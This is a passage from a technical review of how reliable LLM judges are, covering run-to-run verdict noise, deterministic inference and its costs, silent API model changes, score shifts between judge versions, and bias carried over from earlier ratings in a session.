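Gemini's flips mostly canceled out in its rankings of the ten models. Its top one, top three and top five were the same models in all ten runs, and no model's overall result against the reference changed from a win to a loss. But two Llama models with nearly equal win rates on AlpacaEval (39.6% and 39.3%) swapped places in four of the ten runs. The noisier judges' rankings were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how ties are broken. Sonnet 4.6 kept the same top three, but its top five differed in 53% of pairs. Haiku's top five also differed in 36% to 56% of pairs, because two models were so close at the cutoff that its rare flips could swap them.

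These rankings average at least 500 verdicts per model. Averaging would also help the mean adherence over a 2,000-step run, but not a single step's score or a short stretch of the drift curve.

Ayyagari also estimated how much of a ranking would hold with different prompts. On Arena-Hard, six or seven of the nine pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate, depending on the judge. Nearly all of this uncertainty came from the limited sample of prompts, and judge noise made at most one more pair inseparable. Changing the judge mattered more than rerunning the same one. Of 15 expected orderings, such as a vendor's larger model beating its smaller one, 12 held in every Gemini run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them. Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from incomplete answers, since about 13% of all answers hit a length limit.

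Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 give a rough comparison between the effect of a version change and noise. Their Arena-Hard rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.78, so about 5 of the 45 pairs of models were in the opposite order. Two runs of the same version differed on about two pairs, with an average correlation of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6. The version change therefore had a larger effect than a typical rerun, though the two least similar runs of the noisiest judge had a correlation of only 0.69. Sonnet 4.6 was more repeatable than 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less repeatable on MT-Bench, so a judge's flip rate on one task may not carry over to another.

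### How far the results carry over

The study shows that the verdicts vary but does not establish why. Ayyagari had no access to the servers and, drawing on earlier work, lists batching, expert routing and hardware differences as likely causes. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran all four judges only on Google Cloud and called them by alias rather than by dated snapshot. The reported version of each judge stayed the same, but a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the version name.

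The platform may also have returned some stored answers instead of running the judge again. The measured flip rates would then be too low, and if this happened more often for Haiku, it could explain part of the 40-fold difference. The pilot study is another reason for caution, because Haiku's flip rate there was about 2.9% on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, more than 20 times its rate in the main study. The pilot used a different answer pair, prompt and answer format, any of which could explain the higher rate. Reversing the order of the two answers hardly changed the rate (2.86% and 2.89%), so order does not explain the flips in that pair.

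Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and its flip rate might be higher or lower with a normal budget. In the pilot, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to repetition loops, a known problem at temperature zero, which used up the token limit before Gemini gave a verdict. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated these failures.

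### What it costs to get identical answers

The most direct fix is batch-invariant inference, in which the GPU adds the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman answers were identical. Inference is slower, because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds by default, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

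LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for deterministic inference in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models at the time. The slowdown can be larger when requests that need repeatable answers share a server with others. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests at once, and making one of them repeatable cut the total speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. In *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard method, but this figure is for one operation, not a whole answer.

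Newer methods avoid some of this slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then recompute them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token does not match, the server goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the server skips the check for requests that don't need repeatable answers. *CoRun* instead pads batches to keep their shape constant, since most standard operations give a token the same result at any position in a batch of the same shape.

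Higher numerical precision reduces the rounding errors without fixing their order. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a small reasoning model on the 30-question AIME 2024 math contest, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points (just under three questions) in BF16 and zero in FP32. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviations were 1.04 and 0.12 points, so FP32 does not guarantee identical results. FP32 also takes more time and memory. Their LayerCast method saves memory by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Du and colleagues recompute only the model's last layer in FP32, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of answers that matched between formats by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared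 at batch sizes of 8 or more.

All of these methods require control over the server. A team that runs an open-weight judge can use them, while a team that calls a proprietary judge through an API depends on what the provider offers.

### Seeds, stored answers and self-hosted judges

A seed fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens. At temperature zero, there are no random picks, so a seed makes no difference. At higher temperatures, a seed makes the picks repeatable only if the probabilities are the same each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control numerical differences or batching. SGLang's deterministic mode combines a seed for each request with batch-invariant calculation, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even at a temperature of 0.7.

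A stored answer is identical every time because the judge does not run again. It keeps a record of the score a team acted on, but five copies of a stored 6 look like perfect consistency and give no information about noise. To measure noise, a team has to turn off answer storage or add a meaningless string to each prompt, and Ayyagari notes that the string can itself affect the verdict. When only the beginning of a prompt is stored, the judge still generates a new answer.

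A team that runs the judge on its own server is protected from silent model updates, but SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, do not give repeatable answers by default. Even with batch-invariant inference, a new GPU type, software version or number format can change the results. To reproduce the billing run's scores a year later, an auditor needs the same model files and setup.

Repeatable scores can still be arbitrary. If the judge is almost evenly split between a 4 and a 7 for the logging edit, a deterministic server returns the same score every time, but a change as trivial as a new timestamp in the prompt could produce the other score. Sampling at a higher temperature with five fixed seeds can reveal the split, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce the five scores.

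### Why noise gathers at ambiguous steps

In the earlier example, the judge gave the logging edit a 7 or a 4 depending on its reasoning. Suppose the choice comes down to a single word, "necessary" or "unnecessary". In Du and colleagues' tests, changing the number format typically shifted a logit by about 0.026. If batching causes errors of the same size, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between the two logits varies with a standard deviation of about 0.037. The judge would then pick the less likely word this often:

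| Probabilities of the two words | Gap between logits | Less likely word at temperature 1 | Less likely word at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2% and 49.8% | 0.01 | 49.8% | 39% |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.3% |
| 98% and 2% | 3.9 | 2% | almost never |

Temperature zero removes nearly all of the noise in the second case but little in the first, where scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. It makes noise less common but does not reduce its size when it occurs.

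Near-ties between words are common even when the step is clear. In Du and colleagues' tests, the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart for 0.7% to 1.4% of tokens, so a 200-token rationale would contain one to three near-ties. Most probably affect only the wording. But on a debatable step such as the logging edit, a different word early on could lead to a different argument and a different score.

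The judge studies fit this explanation, since a minority of items accounted for all the flips. But they don't prove it. Ayyagari treats the items that flipped as close calls without independently measuring how close they were, and none of the items were steps from an agent run.

If it is right, an average flip rate can be misleading for a long run. Suppose a judge with Gemini's waver fraction and conditional intensity on Arena-Hard labels each of the billing agent's 2,000 steps "on goal" or "off goal". It would waver on 250 of them. If 200 of those fell within the 400 steps in which the agent began to tidy up unrelated files, the flip rate would be about 20% in that stretch and 1% elsewhere, but still 5% over the whole run.

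## Changes in scoring when the judge model is updated

During the billing agent's three-week run, its judge could change in three ways. The team could switch to a newly announced version. The provider could point the alias in the team's script to a new version. Or the provider could silently change something behind a name that should stay fixed, such as the model's weights, a hidden system prompt or the servers that run it. The team would know about its own switch and could usually learn of a redirected alias from the provider's announcements or the version name returned with a reply, but neither would reveal a silent change.

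Most of the evidence comes from studies that gave the same items to two named versions of a judge. Their results apply to deliberate switches and redirected aliases, since both replace one named version with another. For silent changes, the results only indicate how far scores could move if a provider swapped in a different version unannounced. They do not show how often that happens, and many silent changes are probably smaller, such as a switch to a compressed copy of the same model.

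### How often models change behind a fixed name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow a request to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 did much better on the same task in June than in March. Those were named versions, and *ChatLog* (2023) comes closer to measuring unannounced changes because it put the same benchmark questions to ChatGPT every month and, for some of them, every day.

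In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) audited 189 endpoints from 10 providers. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a minimal prompt and asked for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, for the reasons in the previous section, so a single difference does not show that the model has changed. The test therefore compares the average log probabilities of a group of requests from before a given time with those of a group from after it. It then shuffles the requests between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

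At six of the ten providers, the test found 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes are equally likely at any time, a judge on an average endpoint has about a 6% chance of changing during a three-week run, and a judge at Fireworks has about a 12% chance.

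The test detects any systematic difference, including new hardware, and in the laboratory it could detect a single step of additional training, so some of the changes counted in these rates may have had no visible effect on what the models wrote. The test also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of endpoints did. Most of the six providers mainly serve open-weight models, so the rates are weak evidence about the proprietary models that many teams use as judges.

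A newer method needs only the model's output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. The two most likely tokens are almost tied for these "border inputs", so a tiny change in the model can change the mix of answers. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity to a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are exactly tied, and falls to zero if one token leads. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and found border inputs easily at most of them. The steps that a judge scores least consistently may therefore also be the first whose scores shift after a small, unannounced change to the model, although nobody has tested this on scores that follow a long rationale.

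Some silent changes later became public. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault lowered 16% of a judge's scores by 2 points, the average would fall by only 0.32, and the drift curve would mainly look noisier instead of dropping in one clean step.

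A position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes that authors whose main results depend on a hosted model publish a small drift-audit package. The package would contain a few test prompts with properties that should never change (a valid output format, a correct tool call, a refusal), a machine-readable record of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the tests. The paper also proposes that providers publish machine-readable lists of changes. For a judge, the test prompts would need to include items to score, because scores can change a lot while the output format stays valid.

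### Origin, order and resolution

If an update only made a judge stricter by the same amount on every step, the severity term S(v) in the four-part sum would describe it fully. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, argue that an update can do two other kinds of damage. They write the score that judge version v gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, and the offset b_v raises or lowers the total. The function g_v converts the total into a score on the rating scale. It always increases, so a higher total never gets a lower score.

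If only b_v changes, the judge's origin moves, so all items shift together and keep their order. If the weights w_v change, the order can change, because an item that is strong on one criterion may overtake one that is strong on another. If g_v becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution, and different totals produce almost the same score, or exactly the same score on a whole-number scale.

Suppose the adherence judge considers two criteria, each from 0 to 10: how relevant a step is to the migration, and how well it leaves everything else alone. The logging edit gets 8 for relevance and 4 for restraint. A step in which the agent reads the old library's documentation gets 5 and 9. The old judge gives relevance a weight of 0.8 and restraint 0.2, so the totals are 7.2 and 5.8. After rounding, the possible updates look like this:

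| Judge | Logging edit | Reading the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 7 | 6 |
| Moved origin (offset of −2) | 5 | 4 |
| Changed order (weights of 0.4 and 0.6) | 6 | 7 |
| Lost resolution | 7 | 7 |

With the changed weights, the average of the two scores is still 6.5, so a team that tracked only the average would miss the change. Recalibration can correct a constant shift in the scores, but it can't restore a changed order, because two steps with the same old score may need different new ones. It also can't recover differences between steps from a judge that gives every step a 7.

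The equation is an idealization. Researchers don't observe z(x) or the weights, so they can identify the type of change from the scores but not which criterion now counts for more. A real update can also combine all three types.

### Three updates of open-weight judges

So that only the model changed, Zhang and Yang downloaded fixed copies of three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 (both with 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 and 4 (27 and 31 billion) and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 (both 24 billion). The judges rated research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' scores and verified flaws were available. Every rating was a fresh call with the same prompt at temperature 0.6. A test set of 48 proposals included 12 without flaws and 12 with known flaws, and a larger pool contained another 300.

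| Update | Change in mean score on the pool | Separation of sound from flawed proposals | Rank correlation between versions | Rank correlation between runs of one version (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

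SD stands for standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals in the test set, relative to the spread within each group. The last column is needed because noise alone changes a ranking when the same judge rates the proposals again.

The Qwen update mostly shifted scores in the same direction. The new version was more lenient with weak, average and strong proposals, and its ranking agreed with the old version's almost as closely as two runs of the same version agreed with each other.

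Gemma's mean score changed little because larger changes partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter with the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient with the third they rated highest. The best evidence that it also ranks proposals differently is that the rank correlation was 0.51 between the versions, against at least 0.70 between runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang see the opposite shifts for low-rated and high-rated proposals as the clearest sign of a changed order, but a judge that simply used more of the scale would produce those shifts without reordering anything. The new order may well be better, since of the six open-weight judges, Gemma 4 agreed best with human reviewers about which proposals were sound (a rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the rest).

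Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. All 252 replies were readable, and their explanations were specific to each proposal. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, version 3.2 listed more on average for the flawed proposals (8.75) than for the sound ones (8.0), whereas version 3.1 listed more for the sound ones. The new judge could still tell the proposals apart to some extent, but its scores did not reflect the difference. Checks of output format and repeatability would not have detected this problem.

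The failure depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature between 0, 0.6 and 1 made almost no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of test proposals given the most common score from 90% to 65% and raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On a set of code-review tasks, the new version easily separated good code from bad. If an adherence judge failed like this partway through a run, the drift curve would go flat, and the agent could be mistaken for a perfectly steady one.

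Zhang and Yang report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed after the Mistral update. This figure needs careful interpretation because 86% of all pairs are tied, so membership of the top group depends heavily on how the ranking breaks ties. Their later analysis of repeated runs implies a figure of about 34%, only 14 percentage points more than noise alone would cause.

Differences in subject knowledge might also explain why two versions score differently. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, which could be chance, and lists of irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. But the relevant lists covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had verified, so a fuller list might still narrow the gap.

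Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 220 proposals from the pool. DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than v4-flash on the test set, though v4-pro is a more capable model in the same range, not a newer version. Both GPT models were dated snapshots, but they treat the results as descriptive because silent changes remain possible.

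### Five updates on the same essays

Sunkavalli's essay audit included five pairs of older and newer judges from the same provider. The hypothesis, fixed in advance, was that an update would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with human scores, so anyone monitoring only agreement would miss the change. The audit measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes each mismatch by the square of its size.

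| Update | Shift in mean score (points of 1,000) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
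| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

A minus sign means the newer version was stricter. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The largest, 133 points, equals 1.3 points on a ten-point scale and is about three times the standard deviation of judge noise in the same audit. The smallest, 19 points, is less than half that standard deviation, so it shows up only in an average over many essays.

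The hypothesis failed. Weighted kappa changed in four of the five updates, and for Llama the result was too uncertain to count as unchanged. Sunkavalli concludes that updates are "loud" and that agreement does move with severity. However, the last column of the table shows that correlation with human scores, which ignores constant differences in severity, stayed the same or rose by at most 0.03. Weighted kappa, which is sensitive to those differences, rose in the two updates that made a strict judge more lenient and fell in the two Claude updates that made a strict judge even stricter. Most of the change in agreement is therefore probably the severity shift itself, measured in another way. A team would have a fair chance of noticing updates like these by monitoring weighted kappa, but would see almost no change in correlation, even for Sonnet 4.6.

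All the judges in this comparison ran on one hosting platform, so each pair may also differ in the software and hardware used to run the models. The shifts therefore can't be attributed to the models alone, as they can in the open-weight comparison. The audit also reports average shifts and agreement with humans but not how much two versions reordered the essays, so its results can't be used to distinguish a uniform shift in scores from a change in the essays' order.

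### Peer reviews before and after an update

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest effects. In November 2026, Guo had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before anyone knew which would be accepted. The models filled in the official review form, which ends with a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The accept share is the percentage of papers rated 3 or 4.

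On 183 randomly chosen papers, the accept share fell from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60 of those papers, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. Noise can't explain the drops, since rerunning each model on about two dozen papers moved between one and five of them across the threshold, some in each direction. Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews, so the older versions were far more generous than people and the newer ones somewhat harsher.

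The rating scale accounts for much of the size of the drop. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a slightly lower opinion of a paper near the threshold changes the verdict. If nearly all ratings on the random papers were also 2s and 3s, a 52-percentage-point drop in the accept share means that the average rating fell by about half a point, or 17% of the distance from 1 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6's essay scores fell by not much less, 13% of the scale. Labeling steps "on goal" or "off goal" would exaggerate the effect of a judge update in the same way.

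The two Opus versions differed in both the zero point of their scoring scale and their ranking of the papers. Guo also asked the models for each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73, while two runs of the same version reached 0.87 and 0.94 on a smaller set. The versions still disagreed when the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

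To find where the change arises, Guo separated writing a critique from rating it. Guo removed every score and recommendation from the critiques, then had both versions rate both sets without seeing the papers. These ratings split the difference in accept share between the versions into three parts. The critique part is the effect of replacing the old version's critiques with the new version's. The scorer part is the effect of having the new version, rather than the old one, rate the same critiques. The verdict part is the remainder, the change in how far a judge's rating in its own review exceeds its rating of the critique alone. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of the 79 papers in its own reviews but 28% when it saw only its critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the difference was 7 points (14% against 7%), so the verdict part is −30 points.

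| Update | Papers | What the scorer sees | Total change | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | 79 | Critique | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → 4 Hydrogen | 24 | Critique | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol → 6.1 Sol | 24 | Critique | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
| Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | 22 | Paper and critique | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Sol → 6.1 Sol | 24 | Paper and critique | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |

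For Opus and Gemini, a large part of the change is already in the critiques. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, found the same 35-point difference between the two sets of Opus critiques. When the critiques were rewritten in neutral language that kept every technical point, a 24-point difference remained, so the harsher tone explains only some of it. In the rewritten critiques, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, which suggests that the newer version listed more real problems, not just more invented ones. However, no human checked the weaknesses.

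The scorer's contribution is less stable. Given the same Opus critiques, the newer version scored more leniently than the older one when it had only the critique, and more strictly when it also had the paper. The GPT results also change considerably when the scorer has the paper, so the exact split depends on the design.

Zhang and Yang reached a similar result by having another model compare the explanations that the old and new versions gave for the same proposal. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the two explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the remaining cases, the versions pointed to different defects. An updated adherence judge may therefore find different faults in the logging edit, as well as score the same faults differently.

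### Whether newer judges are more accurate or harsher

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested whether newer or larger judge models are better, using four sets of judgments with known human labels. It compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model and four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the sets ask which of two answers is better, and on these the paper made 18 comparisons between one release or size and the next. Accuracy improved reliably only from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size, on two of the three sets. On one of them, it rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a significant difference, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next.

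The MiniMax result is the relevant one for most teams, because switching to a larger model is not an update. It covers a single model family, and the test could have missed a small real gain. It also can't show that the MiniMax judges were stable, because two versions can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Nor does a choice between two answers reveal severity, since a stricter judge marks both of them down. An update could therefore lower every adherence score by a point without changing this kind of accuracy.

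The belief that newer judges are harsher has a little more support, but it doesn't hold as a general rule. Zhang and Yang, Sunkavalli and Guo together cover 20 updates, leaving aside the DeepSeek comparison and counting only steps between consecutive generations in Guo's audit. The newer version was clearly stricter in 10, clearly more lenient in 4 and not clearly different in 6. Three of the 10 start from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's lighter and cheaper line, so part of the difference from the Gemini 4 models may come from the type of model rather than its age. One of the four lenient cases is Mistral, whose average score means little after the loss of resolution.

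Successive updates within one product line can shift scores in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with essays from version 4 to 4.5 and much stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. In Guo's sample of 24 papers, the share that Claude Opus accepted fell by 36 points from 4.6 to 4.7, rose by 8 from 4.7 to 4.8, fell by 38 from 4.8 to 5 and fell by 4 from 5 to 5.5. Only the two large drops are clearly more than chance. The recent proprietary models in these studies have mostly become stricter, but the studies cover too few models and focus too much on peer review to support a prediction about the next release.

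Zhang and Yang suggest that updates tend to correct the old version's errors. The old Qwen scored sound proposals too low, and the new one is more lenient; the old Gemma scored flawed proposals too high, and the new one is stricter. The essay results do not support this as a general pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite moved closer to the human average, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 moved further below it, and Llama went from 30 points above it to 40 below.

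A judge's severity also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored essays 147 points out of 1,000 below the human reference, which made it one of the strictest judges in Sunkavalli's audit. On Guo's sample of 24 papers, it was the most lenient Opus version and accepted 82%, while human reviewers accepted 31%. A team therefore can't infer from essay scores or peer reviews whether an update will raise or lower the ratings of an agent's steps, and none of these studies included such ratings.

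## Ratings that depend on earlier ratings in the same session

A language model that a script calls afresh for each step cannot become tired, bored or stricter, as a person might after rating 1,000 steps, because its weights stay the same between calls and its prompt contains nothing from earlier calls. If the average score still moves over thousands of calls by more than noise can explain, the cause must lie in the items (including any history the script sends with each step), the judge's version or the serving system.

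This reasoning fails once the prompt includes earlier ratings, which happens when the script keeps one long conversation going, asks for several ratings in one reply, or adds stored scores to the prompt. A growing run history can also affect scores, even if it contains no ratings.

### One long conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", measured how earlier questions and answers in a conversation affect a model's later judgments. It tested 12 models from five providers, using 84,088 calls. The models answered yes/no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged each of 63 test items ten times in a fresh conversation, and ten times after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. Temkit wrote these histories so that the answers were 90%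 "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

The bias score is the target answer's share of responses after the history minus its share in fresh conversations. The target was "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two. The average score was −0.054, which Temkit reports as a shift of about five percentage points. But this average combines −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories, −0.101 after balanced ones and +0.053 after mostly-"yes" ones, so opposite signs partly cancel. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of item, model and history, although some of those changes would probably also occur between two sets of fresh calls.

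The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes a general pull toward "no", but under its formula, a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means that "no" became less common. Its examples also show a model switching from "no" to "yes" after such a history.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because about 7% of the replies had no readable yes or no. These were more common in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%). Temkit measured a standardized effect (the average bias score divided by the standard deviation of the scores) of −0.17. It would be −0.025 if every unreadable reply had counted against the effect, and −0.32 if every one had counted in its favor. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the average effect of five points could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Neither extreme is likely, but the large number of calls makes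 the result look more precise than it is.

Carry-over was strongest on items where the models' fresh answers disagreed most. The average bias score was −0.041 when all the fresh answers to an item agreed, and −0.135 when about a fifth or more of them differed from the majority. If the same pattern held in the billing run, carry-over would be greatest on debatable steps such as the logging edit, where noise is probably greatest too.

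Fifty earlier turns had about the same effect as five. If adherence scores behave the same way, carry-over would be nearly complete after the first few steps and raise or lower almost the whole drift curve instead of tilting it. However, when the history was balanced, the shift grew slightly with the history's length. In a separate test of token probabilities, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" rose by another 4 points between 5 and 50 turns when the turns were mostly "no", and by another 13 points when they were mostly "yes". Temkit did not test histories of one to four turns, so it is unknown how quickly the effect appears.

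Another experiment placed five "no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a history of 50 turns, with the other 45 balanced. The average bias score for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B was between −0.36 and −0.39 for all three placements, and Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough to cause the bias. But 50 balanced turns produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 for the same two models on the same code-review items, so the five extra "no" turns may have contributed nothing.

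The earlier turns seem to matter because they were judgments. When Temkit replaced the balanced history with 50 factual questions, the scores shrank to −0.05 and −0.18, so a long conversation alone had much less effect than a long series of judgments.

### When the items change along with the history

In those experiments, the models hadn't given the earlier answers themselves. Temkit also had three small models judge all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, so each model's own answers became its history. In the fixed order, seven clearly good items came first, followed by seven ambiguous ones and seven clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the third position to 100% by the fourteenth.

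A judge without any carry-over would show much the same rise because the items got worse, as Temkit acknowledges. In the fixed order, the average bias score was only −0.015 and not statistically significant when measured against fresh ratings of the same items, which accounts for their difficulty.

When good and bad items alternated, there was no significant trend across positions. The correlation was −0.25, but with only 21 positions it would have to be stronger than about 0.43 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate trend. The average bias score in this balanced order was −0.116, so alternating the items did not eliminate carry-over.

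The steps of an agent run come in a fixed order. The billing agent installs the new library early and tidies up late, so its later steps may really serve the goal less well. If a judge rates the whole run in one conversation and its ratings fall, the cause could be the steps themselves, the influence of earlier ratings, or both. Rating the steps of a finished run in random order helps to separate these causes.

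### An earlier score in the prompt

A script can also give the judge an earlier score without the earlier conversation, for example when an agent submits revised work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models and 20 fixed texts. The judges rated each text from 0 to 5 with no extra information, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality, but the judges were not told this. Of 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score.

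When the prompt included the prior score, average ratings were lower for all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.71 points. For seven of them, the drop was larger than the uncertainty from the choice of texts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest drop, equal to 14% of the scale and about the same as the largest shift between versions in Sunkavalli's essay audit. GPT-4.1 had the next largest, at 0.41 points.

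Kapetanovic and colleagues call the effect anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number that someone has just seen. The evidence that ratings move toward the prior score itself is mixed. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average rating was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full block, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On one of the summaries, each additional point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new rating by about 0.27. The attempt number always appeared with the score, so the experiment can't isolate the score's effect. Every prior score was low, so it also can't show whether a high one would raise ratings.

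The prior score supposedly referred to an earlier version of the same text. An adherence judge rating step 1,200 might give less weight to the score it sees for step 1,199, because that score is for a different item.

Instructions to ignore the block had mixed results. On the summary, a warning made GPT-4.1's ratings independent of the prior score's value, but the total drop was still 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better on 219 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. A wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning, but with it, accuracy was 74% with or without the label. Leaving out the old score is simpler than relying on a warning, which a team would need to test on its own task.

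### Several ratings in one reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so when a reply contains several scores, the later ones can depend on the earlier ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) described this for models that are now outdated. GPT-4 rated news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts.

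Carry-over may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 might have treated the two qualities as nearly the same in separate calls too. In a second experiment, order had only a small effect on accuracy: when coherence moved from first to fourth place in GPT-3.5's reply, the rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' fell from 0.40 to 0.37.

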